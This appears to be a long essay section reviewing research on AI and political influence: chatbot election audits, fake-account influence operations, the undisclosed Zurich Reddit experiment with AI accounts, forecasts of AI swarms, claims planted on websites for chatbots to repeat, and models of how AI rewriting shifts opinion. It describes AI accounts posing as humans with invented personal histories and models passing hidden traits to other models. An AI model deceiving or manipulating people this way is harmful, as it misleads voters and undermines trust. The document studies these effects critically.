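International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test by researchers at Convovo, a design studio. They used the models' APIs to ask two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, and ordered them not to hedge. Grok, from Elon Musk's company, picked Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's model picked Democrats in 97%. The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, although simple rewording could get around this. The test shows that the models have leanings, but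 it doesn't show what people normally see, because few voters would ask in that way.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, in the last four days before the vote. Through each person's own account, a browser extension asked ChatGPT the same questions about candidates, the government, local election news and whom to vote for.

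The researchers wanted to know whether ChatGPT's answers depended on its memory, which stores information about a user from earlier conversations. Columbia Journalism Review describes a study of 2,050 stored memories from 80 people, in which the system had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request.

ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so a single comparison with and without memory could not show whether memory made a difference. The extension submitted each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which setting had produced it. If memory had no effect, answers from different settings would differ no more than two answers from the same setting.

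They differed slightly more, and the answers with memory leaned towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. The answer with memory was at least a point closer to the user's party in 19% of comparisons and at least a point further away in 14%. ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

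About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users, putting questions in the past tense where appropriate. CITP Blog reports that ChatGPT now named a better match in 34 of 616 answers about whom the user should have voted for. Most of these answers favoured Democrats, and they were equally common with memory on and off, so ChatGPT was not simply tailoring its choice to the user. The lean towards the user's party was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant.

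The researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT became less cautious because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. ChatGPT also stopped citing Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies official voting information, which OpenAI had added as a source for the midterms. It cited Democracy Works in 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice before the vote and in none afterwards. The researchers could not show that losing this source made ChatGPT less cautious.

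There is also some doubt about the slant itself, because the results are preliminary and one of the two AI judges came from OpenAI, whose chatbot was being tested. The order in which answers named the candidates doesn't depend on a judge. With memory on, the share of answers that named the Republican first fell from 56% to 48% for Democrats, which fits a slant towards the user's party. The share also fell for Republicans, from 59% to 56%, which doesn't fit such a slant, though that change could be due to chance.

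Even if the answers do shift toward a user's politics, the reason may be relevance rather than flattery. ChatGPT might tell a factory worker more about tariffs and jobs because they affect her, and that answer could end up closer to her party's view. The audits measured only the answers, so they can't show whether anyone's opinion changed.

A lean that is the same for all users could matter more than a personal pull towards each user's own party, which partly cancels out between Democrats and Republicans. On the news questions that the researchers asked in both audits, answers averaged about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side, roughly nine times the personal pull. The judges may have leanings of their own, though, and a fair answer to some questions will favour one party.

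In either case, users would have little chance of noticing. The researchers needed four answers to every question and more than a hundred accounts to detect the effect of personalisation. A voter who asks once gets an answer that probably looks reasonable, and can't compare it with the answers ChatGPT gives other users.

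## Machine accounts that pose as people

Most people in the chatbot experiments knew they were talking to a machine. On a social network, though, a machine can pass for another user, with a name, a photograph and opinions about the local football club. Readers don't know where its posts come from, and usually don't know what they are meant to achieve.

### What an influence operation has to get right

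An influence operation that uses fake accounts has to succeed at several steps in order, and failure at any step prevents the later ones.

| Stage | What can go wrong | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Producing content | Writers and translators cost money | Makes text, images and translation much cheaper |
| Seeming human | Readers or the platform spot the fakes | Removes clumsy language, but can leave new traces |
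| Reaching real people | Only other fake accounts see the posts | Little by itself |
| Changing minds | Readers already agree, or don't care | May help if the accounts hold conversations |
| Changing behaviour | People change their opinion and then stay at home | Nobody has measured this well |

AI has cut costs most in the first two stages. *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, from Georgetown's McCourt School, notes that older fake accounts often misused slang or copied their material, whereas AI can write in the style of a particular community. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) says AI has lowered the cost enough for many more firms to offer influence operations as a service.

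Suppose a campaign posts 10,000 comments about a city's referendum on a new stadium. The platform removes half of them, and the rest reach 8,000 residents. One in 100 of them changes their mind, and half of those vote, so the campaign gains 40 votes. With AI, it could write 100,000 comments for the same money. It would gain 400 votes if the comments reached 80,000 residents, but far fewer if they reached only the same 8,000.

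A program that fakes survey answers or public comments on a proposed law only has to fool the people who count them, so it doesn't need to persuade readers.

### Russian accounts in the 2016 election

Before language models could write convincing posts, a large influence operation needed many staff. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, an organisation closely linked to the Russian government, ran accounts that posed as Americans. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, 400 people produced its material. At its height, the agency published almost 1,000 items a week, and it reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users.

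That estimate counts people who could have seen even one item in two years. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured exposure in more detail in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. They surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and collected the posts that appeared in those users' feeds.

About 63% of the users studied had at least one post from a Russian account in their feed, which suggests that some 32 million Americans did. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. The paper's totals imply that over eight months the most exposed 1%, about 15 people, averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts each in their feeds, while the least exposed 90% averaged about ten.

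Few people followed the Russian accounts, and most of the posts reached people's feeds because ordinary accounts had shared them. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. People who called themselves strong Republicans had roughly nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. The operation seems to have favoured Donald Trump, so it mostly reached people who already supported him.

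Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in people's positions on eight issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. Their best estimate of the posts' effect was a loss of 0.18 percentage points for Trump among Twitter users, with a plausible range from a loss of 1.15 points to a gain of 0.78. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so even a gain of 0.78 points among them would come to about 0.16 points among all adults, well below Trump's 0.77-point margin in Wisconsin.

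Exposure to the posts was not random, so the study can't rule out a small effect hidden by other factors. It also doesn't cover Facebook, images and videos, or the hacking of political opponents. Eady and colleagues add that an operation can have an effect through the public reaction to it, for example if the debate about Russian interference made Americans trust their elections less.

### A propaganda site that switched to AI

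DC Weekly, part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news site and invented its journalists. Until 20 September 2023, it copied articles from other websites almost word for word. After that, it used a language model to rewrite them with a political slant. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) used this switch to measure how AI affected the operation.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in its busier earlier months, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Both kinds increased agreement with the article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. AI therefore seems to have increased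 the site's output without a measurable loss of quality, although the operators may have changed other things at the same time.

Their quality control was poor, and some articles still contained the language model's notes on how it had followed instructions to favour Republicans or take a cynical tone about NATO. Attentive readers could have noticed these notes, and the researchers used them to date the switch.

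Wack and colleagues did not measure how many people read DC Weekly. They think that most of its AI articles were there to make it look like a real news outlet when it published an invented story. One such story claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. It needed real people with real followers to spread it, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

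The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Exposing a site this cheap to build does its operators little damage, and several nearly identical sites using the same methods soon appeared.

Other operations have had less success with AI. NBC News' *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) describes an analysis by Graphika, a company that studies social networks. All nine operations it examined, including Chinese and Russian ones, had increasingly adopted AI but often used it badly.

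### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone who makes them reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to reply to these posts. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments.

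The researchers read every comment before it appeared and say they checked that none was harmful. But the forum's moderators say the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among others.

The team's unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reports how often each kind of comment earned a delta. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI.

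| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster, such as likely age and politics | 18.0% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past | 9.0% |
| Human users | 2.7% |

The profile made no clear difference, as in the large British experiments on political persuasion. The study randomly assigned which AI replied to a post, but not whether an AI or a person replied, so the large gap between AI and humans does not come from a randomized comparison. The human figure also includes hastily written replies.

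The researchers also discarded every post that its author later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high. But even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the average AI rate would have been between 6% and 7%, still more than twice the human rate. *We can't tell if we're being persuaded*, in the University of Melbourne's *Pursuit*, calls the research flawed but the ethical breach the bigger problem.

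Some of the AI's success may have come from the invented personal histories. A commenter who claims personal experience offers evidence as well as an argument, and readers can't check it. The summary doesn't compare comments with and without such claims, so it can't show how much they helped. It also doesn't show whether the changes of opinion lasted, since a delta records only what someone said in the thread.

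*Can AI Change Your View?* reports that users never raised the concern that AI had written the comments. This doesn't fully establish that the accounts went undetected, since Reddit had already removed some of them for breaking its terms of service. The forum's rules may also have discouraged members from voicing suspicions, because the moderators later had to reassure them that they were allowed to discuss the fake accounts.

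The experiment became known because the researchers disclosed it to the forum's moderators in March 2025, as their approved plan required. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and told the forum's members in late April. In their post, *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) said they would have refused permission if asked. They also said the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without first consulting the ethics commission.

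The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, who called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. That method treats people better, but it can't show how they would have responded to a new argument.

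The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned all the accounts and was preparing legal demands. The university then announced that the researchers had decided "on their own accord" not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

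### AI swarms, a forecast

The Zurich accounts had human supervisors. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in January 2026, forecasts what could happen without them. It defines a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards a common goal in different voices, and adapt to people's reactions with very little human oversight. A swarm could also operate on several platforms at once.

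Their main worry is false consensus. Suppose a woman reads complaints about the new bus timetable from six accounts that seem to belong to unconnected neighbours. She would reasonably count them as six pieces of evidence, but if one operator controls all six accounts, she has only one person's claim, and that person may not use the bus. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike, so a swarm whose members varied their habits would be harder to detect.

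The paper calls the harms it describes "conditional claims" and doesn't report an experiment with a swarm. It lists developments that might limit the damage, such as people moving to smaller communities or relying more on news outlets they trust.

Schroeder and colleagues treat the Russian operation of 2016 as an example of what human staff couldn't do cheaply or quickly enough, but cost and speed explain only part of its failure. The Russian posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them, and in most feeds far more posts came from news organisations and politicians. Writing faster would not have solved either problem. A swarm of AI accounts might do better if the accounts joined communities and stayed until people trusted them, but nobody has shown how often that would work. The Zurich experiment offers some support, because people responded to AI accounts they didn't know, but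 those people had invited strangers to argue with them.

### The 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, both open and covert campaigns could use much better AI than in 2024. By the last weekend before the vote, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified nearly 300 AI-generated advertisements. Their sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent more than $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat running in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

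These advertisements were mostly ordinary campaigning with new tools. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, released the Bible video through his own campaign, and many of the scenes were too absurd for viewers to believe. AI may have made the videos cheap to produce, but their sponsors still spent an average of more than $600,000 to promote each one.

El-Sayed and Talarico both won, in an election that went heavily to the Democrats, as many polls had predicted. Either man might have won by more without the advertisements, so their victories don't prove that the advertising failed. The advertisements may also have backfired if voters found them manipulative.

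The covert foreign campaigns appear to have done little. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters but judged the efforts minimal overall. Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. The Russian operation Doppelgänger targeted American, Israeli and French elections at the same time, using more than 50 fake accounts and over 150,000 posts, which more than 1,000 automated accounts promoted. OpenAI linked Iran to another campaign, which had published about 100 articles under invented names since July 2025, mostly about US-Iran relations rather than the midterms.

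Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that most small operations will probably fail to reach an audience but can have more impact if influencers or politicians share their content, as happened with the yacht story.

Some activity may also remain undiscovered. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that some attempts might emerge only much later, and that targets have reason to keep quiet. Private messaging apps are harder to monitor than X, and outside researchers depend on social media companies for data. Axios reported in 2025 that three US agencies had cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations. That left fewer people to look for these operations, which may be partly why they found little.

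### Claims planted for chatbots to repeat

An operation that can't attract readers may still reach people through a chatbot. A chatbot that searches the web for answers can repeat a false claim as soon as a search finds the page. It can also learn the claim from its training text, but that is slower because developers must first train a new model on the text.

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, seems to be designed mainly for the software that collects text for language models. Schroeder and colleagues infer this because the network repeats the same articles across hundreds of web addresses, is awkward to use and gets few human visitors. The evidence is circumstantial, since a badly run propaganda network meant for people might look much the same.

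NewsGuard, an organisation that monitors disinformation, tested ten AI chatbots in 2025 and found that they repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*). The test used claims that the network had already spread, so the figure doesn't measure how much of what chatbots say about the news in general is Russian propaganda.

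The think tank FDD (2026) also caused wide alarm when it reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini cited state-aligned sources in 57% of their answers to about 180 questions on three international conflicts. Each question ended with a request to cite sources, and the count included Al Jazeera, a large news organisation based in Qatar, as well as Pravda. The figure does not measure how often the chatbots repeated propaganda, because a chatbot can cite a government outlet accurately or cite it to report what the government claims.

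The midterms provided a clearer case. In late October, a video showed a supposed former student accusing Talarico of sexual misconduct. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found that the allegation was unfounded and that the video was probably altered with AI. The video also bore the marks of a Russian campaign. When NewsGuard asked Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot about the claim, all three repeated it. AFP ran its own test after fact-checkers had widely debunked the claim, and by then the tools cited the fact-checkers, according to AFP's report in Arab News.

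Google told AFP that its systems had quickly updated to show the latest reporting. Microsoft said that little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked, and that Copilot later identified the claim as fabricated. When a false claim is new, most of the writing about it may come from the people spreading it. Chatbots have plenty of reliable material on older election myths, such as rigged voting machines, and in a test by the Brennan Center for Justice they rejected those myths even when the researchers kept pressing them.

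The companies' answers are not very reassuring, because new rumours can do the most damage in the last days before an election. AFP's retest can't show that the problem had disappeared for every user, since the Princeton audits found that ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time.

Voters who have never heard a rumour are unlikely to ask a chatbot about it. The danger is greater for those who see a video spreading the rumour, doubt it and ask a chatbot whether it is true. Arab News reports a survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for election information. Sixty percent said they had little or no trust in the tools to be unbiased about candidates, but someone checking an accusation may see it as a question of fact rather than bias.

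### How many people the accounts reach

The evidence on fake accounts mostly goes against assumption (c) in the stories, that the influence reaches almost everyone. In 2016, about 13% of American adults had at least one Russian post in their Twitter feeds, but only a tiny fraction got them regularly. The China-linked accounts in 2026 reached hardly anyone outside their own circles. In Life 3.0, by contrast, Tegmark's secret team owns popular film studios and news channels, so people seek out its content.

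A richer or more patient operation could improve its reach by spending years building news sites or online personalities that people like, or by getting its claims to a few politicians and celebrities who already have millions of followers. Text that costs little to produce wouldn't be enough for either approach. Reporters also watch real public figures, so a claim that those figures spread is more likely to be fact-checked.

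Chatbots could spread false claims from fake accounts further, because a single claim that gets into their answers could reach people who have never seen such an account. How many people saw it would depend on how many asked about the subject and how long the companies took to correct the answer. Correcting a claim about a well-known candidate might take a few days. A false claim about a county judge or a local water company could last much longer because fewer people would check it, though fewer would ask about it too.

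An operation may also need to reach only a few thousand people, for example to influence a school board election or the members of one professional forum. The Zurich researchers could write to people individually, which AI has made much cheaper.

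## How influence passes from person to person

People who have never talked to a persuasive chatbot or seen a fake account can still pick up its claims from a friend who has. Most experiments so far have measured how a system affected the people who used it. If those people influence others, the effect on society could be larger than the experiments suggest. It could also be smaller, because friends who were not exposed may pull people back towards their old views.

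AI systems now also alter what people say to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn had a button that rewrote users' posts, and X has one that asks Grok to explain someone else's post. In both cases, readers see another person's opinion after AI has reworded it or added to it.

### What happens when AI improves a post

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues gave nine language models posts and arguments that people had written on 13 disputed topics, such as abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models to improve the posts or turn the arguments into posts, while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. A program scored each text before and after the rewrite, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

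The rewrites tended to shift posts in one direction. One person wrote, with a feminist hashtag, that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made them ugly. A Llama model turned this into a proud statement by someone "unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. On six topics the researchers took from Twitter posts, a version of Google's Gemma made posts more favourable to feminism, abortion, concern about climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and less favourable to atheism.

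The model may tend towards uplifting language, especially as one of the requests was to make the post more engaging. That would explain why it favours both Clinton and Trump, which an ordinary party bias would not. It would also fit the result on atheism, because a cheerful rewrite of a joke about miracles can easily sound religious. Whatever the cause, readers would see more support for some views than the writers had expressed.

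These results exclude rewrites that took the opposite side from the original, since few people would knowingly post them, though a writer in a hurry might not notice the change. Such reversals were common. Gemma turned 61% of posts against feminism into posts in favour, but reversed fewer than 1% of those in favour. For OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Luna, the figures were 19% and about 1%.

No human readers judged the rewrites, and the scoring program misclassified about 18% of the original posts on feminism. Still, the program seems to measure something real, because when the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views, its rewrites shifted in the expected direction.

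An audit that only measures a model's stated opinions could miss this kind of bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that the models' stated opinions were only moderately correlated (0.41) with the slant of their rewrites. For example, their stated opinions favoured atheism, but their edits tended to slant posts against it.

### A model of how opinions spread

To find out what such edits could do to a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues added AI to an opinion model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone in the model has an opinion between 0 and 1, and people talk in rounds. After each round, a person's new opinion is a mixture of the view she started with and the average view she hears from the people she listens to:

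xᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − sᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ(t) | Person i's opinion after t rounds; xᵢ(0) is her original opinion |
| sᵢ | Her stubbornness, meaning the weight she keeps on her original opinion |
| Wᵢⱼ | The share of her attention that goes to person j; her shares add up to 1 |
| f | What the AI does to an opinion between one person expressing it and another hearing it |

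Without AI, f leaves every opinion as it is, and the equation is the 1990 model.

Suppose Maya's original opinion of a new bypass is 0.30, and her stubbornness is 0.4. She gives three-quarters of her attention to her brother, who is at 0.60, and a quarter to a colleague, who is at 0.20. The average she hears is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50, so her new opinion is 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.42. If an AI tool raises the opinion expressed in both people's messages by 0.02, the average she hears becomes 0.52 and her new opinion is 0.432.

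The tool has moved Maya's opinion by 0.012, less than the 0.02 it added, because she keeps some weight on her original view. But in the next round, anyone who listens to Maya hears her new opinion, which the tool may raise by another 0.02.

### How a small push grows or dies out

A simplified case shows how far this can go. Everyone has the same stubbornness s and hears the average opinion of the whole population, and the AI adds b to what they hear. Call the total shift in the average D. Once opinions settle, people hear a view that is D + b away from where the average started. They give it a weight of 1 − s, so:

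D = (1 − s)(D + b), which gives D = b(1 − s)/s

The table shows the shift after each number of rounds when b = 0.02.

| Rounds | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 0.019 | 0.054 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Final shift | 0.020 | 0.080 |

When people give equal weight to their original view and to what they hear, the average opinion moves by the same amount as the AI's push. When they keep only a fifth of the weight on their original view, the average moves four times as far, or eight points on a 100-point scale. When they are more stubborn and keep four-fifths of the weight on it, the average moves by only a quarter of the push, or half a point.

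The shift also depends on the AI continuing to influence people. If the tool disappeared, the average would gradually move back toward people's original views. With s = 0.2, about half the shift would be gone after three rounds.

Real editing tools probably don't push everyone by the same amount. Tsirtsis and colleagues also analyse an AI that pulls every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, which they compare to an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone listens to. Suppose the average opinion is 0.4 and the AI moves each message 5% of the way towards 0.8. The average push starts at 0.02 and weakens as opinions approach 0.8. With s = 0.2, the average opinion rises by 0.067, compared with 0.080 under a constant push of 0.02.

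The researchers then simulated a real network of about 81,000 Twitter users, using edits they had measured from Gemma but assigning the users' opinions and stubbornness themselves. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion moved by up to 8.9 times the AI's initial push, the largest ratio among many combinations of settings. In the simplified case, people would have to give their original view only about 10% of the weight to produce a ratio that high. That seems low for abortion, though people might be that flexible about a less contentious issue, such as a new bypass.

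### What the model leaves out

The simplified case leaves out competing messages. If half of what people heard came through a tool that added 0.02 and the other half through one that subtracted 0.02, the average effect would be zero. News coverage, election campaigns and personal experience can also outweigh a small bias.

The model also assumes that people never forget. In the experiments with debaters, most of an AI's effect on opinions disappeared within a year, so an occasional push may fade before people pass it on. But people can also forget what they used to think, as the essay writers in Bem and McConnell's experiment did. If everyone in the simplified case treated their latest opinion as their original one, nothing would draw them back, and the average would move by b(1 − s) every round until it reached the end of the scale.

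The model also leaves out people who stop listening to friends they disagree with, and people who recognise AI writing and discount it. Tsirtsis and colleagues had no human participants, so their simulations show that a small bias could grow under certain conditions, but not that this has happened. They acknowledge that only a large study on a real platform could measure the effect on a network.

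### Facebook without reshared posts

Resharing is one of the plainest ways a claim passes from person to person online. For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues removed reshared posts from the feeds of a random group of consenting American Facebook users for three months around the 2020 election. The experiment was part of the same project with Meta as the test of the chronological feed.

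According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, people who were not shown reshared posts saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources. They clicked on fewer partisan stories and reacted to fewer posts. They also knew less about the news, so resharing had been informing people as well as exposing them to unreliable sites. Their beliefs and opinions did not detectably change. In a news item from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Andrew Guess says the project found "limited evidence" that features like resharing affected people's political attitudes away from the platform.

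This is good evidence that reshared posts don't have a large, direct effect on the person who sees them. It is weaker evidence about how influence spreads from person to person, because the researchers removed the posts from participants' feeds but not from their friends' feeds.

In the simplified model, if reshared posts push everyone's opinion by b = 0.02 and s is 0.2, the average opinion moves by 0.08. A woman who then joins the experiment stops seeing the posts, but she still listens to friends who see them and whose opinions have already shifted. Her own opinion falls back by only b(1 − s), or 0.016, so the experiment would detect a fifth of the full effect. If s were 0.5, it would detect half.

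The calculation doesn't prove that the experiment missed a larger effect from reshared posts. To look for one, researchers would need to remove reshared posts from the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends and compare these with towns or groups that still saw them. Bagchi and colleagues criticised the chronological-feed study for overlooking Facebook's emergency measures against misinformation. The reshare experiment ran over the same period, so the posts that Guess and colleagues removed may have been less misleading than usual.

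### People who learn from a biased AI

The opinion model treats the AI's bias as fixed, but developers train AI on what people write and do. An AI could therefore pick up a small human bias, amplify it and pass it back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this using a task with correct answers.

Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these judgements, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

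The program amplified the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. People were right only 63% of the time, so it was hard to predict their answers from the faces. When the evidence is poor, a program can improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. To check this explanation, the researchers trained the program on random labels, which had no connection to the faces. The program chose "more sad" every time, although only 53% of the labels were "more sad". When they trained it on almost perfectly accurate labels with the same small imbalance, it didn't amplify the bias.

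Another 50 people then did the task with the biased program. They judged each set of faces, saw the program's answer and could change their own. Before using the program, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Over the 300 rounds with it, their first answers were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it.

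The bias did not grow when participants learned from other people instead of the AI. Glickman and Sharot found that this was partly because people's answers were less biased than the AI's, and partly because participants trusted other people less. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI but only 11% of disagreements with a person. They also learned less of the AI's bias when the researchers presented it as another participant.

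In a separate experiment, 120 people estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. They worked with an accurate program, one that overestimated, and one that made random errors. They said the accurate program had influenced them more than the one that overestimated, but the measured influence of the two was the same. As in the stockings study, people seem to have reported the influence that sounded reasonable.

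The researchers also found a short-term effect with a widely used image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. People chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing these pictures and 38% afterwards. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns did not shift towards white men.

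These experiments show each half of a feedback loop, but not the whole loop. Nobody trained a new program on the answers of people who had learned the bias, so it is unclear whether the bias would keep growing. The researchers also did not test how long the effect lasted. People have no prior commitment to a view on the average mood of 12 strangers, so they may adopt an AI's judgment of it much faster than they would adopt its view of abortion. People who worked with an accurate program became more accurate, which is somewhat reassuring.

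### Words that chatbots favour

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), cited by Tsirtsis and colleagues, looked for AI's influence outside the laboratory in recordings of academic talks and podcasts. They tracked words that ChatGPT uses more often than people used to, such as "delve" and "meticulous". After ChatGPT's release, speakers used several of these words more often than the researchers estimated they would have if it had never appeared.

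The timing makes chance an unlikely explanation, but ChatGPT became available to almost everyone at once, so there was no similar group of people without it. The estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT is therefore less reliable than a control group in a randomised experiment. Some speakers may also have read from scripts written with ChatGPT, though this is less likely in a casual podcast than in a prepared lecture.

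The recordings can't show how a speaker picked up a word. One lecturer may have got "delve" from ChatGPT, and another from a colleague who had never thought about where it came from. Speakers can also start using a word like "meticulous" twice as often without changing their opinions.

### Traits that pass between AI systems

AI systems can also pick up traits from each other. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model named the owl much more often than before. The effect generally appeared only when both models had started from the same underlying model. Companies often train new models on text from older ones, so a new model could acquire an older one's political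 leaning even if a developer read every line of that text and found no slant.

### One label and a crowd that repeats it

Social media users often see other people's reactions to a story before they judge it themselves. If each person follows the crowd, a few early opinions can determine what everyone says. Economists call this an information cascade. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when a platform also adds an AI-generated label indicating whether the story is likely to be true.

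Suppose a reader can tell true stories from false ones 70% of the time, and an AI that labels stories is right 75% of the time. The AI labels a story true, but she thinks it is false. If true and false stories are equally common, the label alone makes the odds 3 to 1 that the story is true, while her impression alone makes them 7 to 3 that it is false. Together they make the odds about 1.3 to 1 that the story is true, so she comments that it is true.

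She would have written the same comment if her impression had agreed with the label, so the next reader can't learn her private impression from it and is in the same position she was. After 200 readers, there may be 200 comments that call the story true, but the chance that it is false is still 25%. If those readers had judged independently, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

In the model, this begins as soon as the AI is at least as accurate as a single reader. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, the first reader trusts her own impression instead, and readers can correct a wrong label or overturn a right one. A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, but readers are less likely to correct them.

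Real readers are less consistent than this. Lu and colleagues fitted their model to an earlier experiment in which people judged news stories with help from an AI that was more accurate than they were. On average, people gave the AI's label less weight than their own impression, but as much weight as the judgements of three to six other people. Most never let the label alone override their own impression, but a minority trusted it enough to do so immediately.

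In simulations, relying too much on a weak AI did more harm than relying too little on a strong one. Showing different users labels from different AI systems made the crowd's judgement more informative. This would help less if those systems tended to make the same mistakes.

The analysis does not include tracking of a real label across a platform, so it doesn't show how often such cascades happen. It describes a risk similar to that of AI swarms, in which one operator poses as several neighbours. With a shared label, the neighbours are real and sincere, but their agreement may still be only one piece of evidence.

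### Drift without a controller

Assumption (d) in the stories was that a single controller directs the influence for a purpose. The studies in this section give several reasons to doubt that influence needs such a controller. Nobody set the face-judging program to favor sadness, and it amplified people's bias because that improved its predictions. A company could add credibility labels purely to help readers and still cause thousands of them to repeat the same mistake. There is also no sign that anyone planned for lecturers to say "delve".

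Without a controller, opinions would drift in one direction only if different AI systems had similar biases. Otherwise, their effects would partly cancel out. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from five families, whose developers include American, French and Chinese companies, mostly leaned the same way. They suggest this may be because the developers trained the models on much of the same internet text. Competition between AI companies may therefore protect people less from this drift than from one company's deliberate campaign, since someone who switches to a rival's writing tool could get much the same slant.

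This evidence shows that a common drift could arise without a controller, but it doesn't show that such a drift has changed public opinion on any political question. Controllers do exist in some cases, such as the Russian operations, which had organisers and aims.

A controller can also cause bias unintentionally. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested X's "Explain this post" feature by sending Grok its published instructions with 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok gave three short pieces of context for each post, and the researchers repeated this five times. Grok's statements supported the writer's view 35% of the time for posts in favour of abortion rights and more than half the time for posts against. The researchers then removed X's guidelines one at a time and found that only the request for insights "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" accounted for the difference.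 Without it, the bias was no longer statistically significant.

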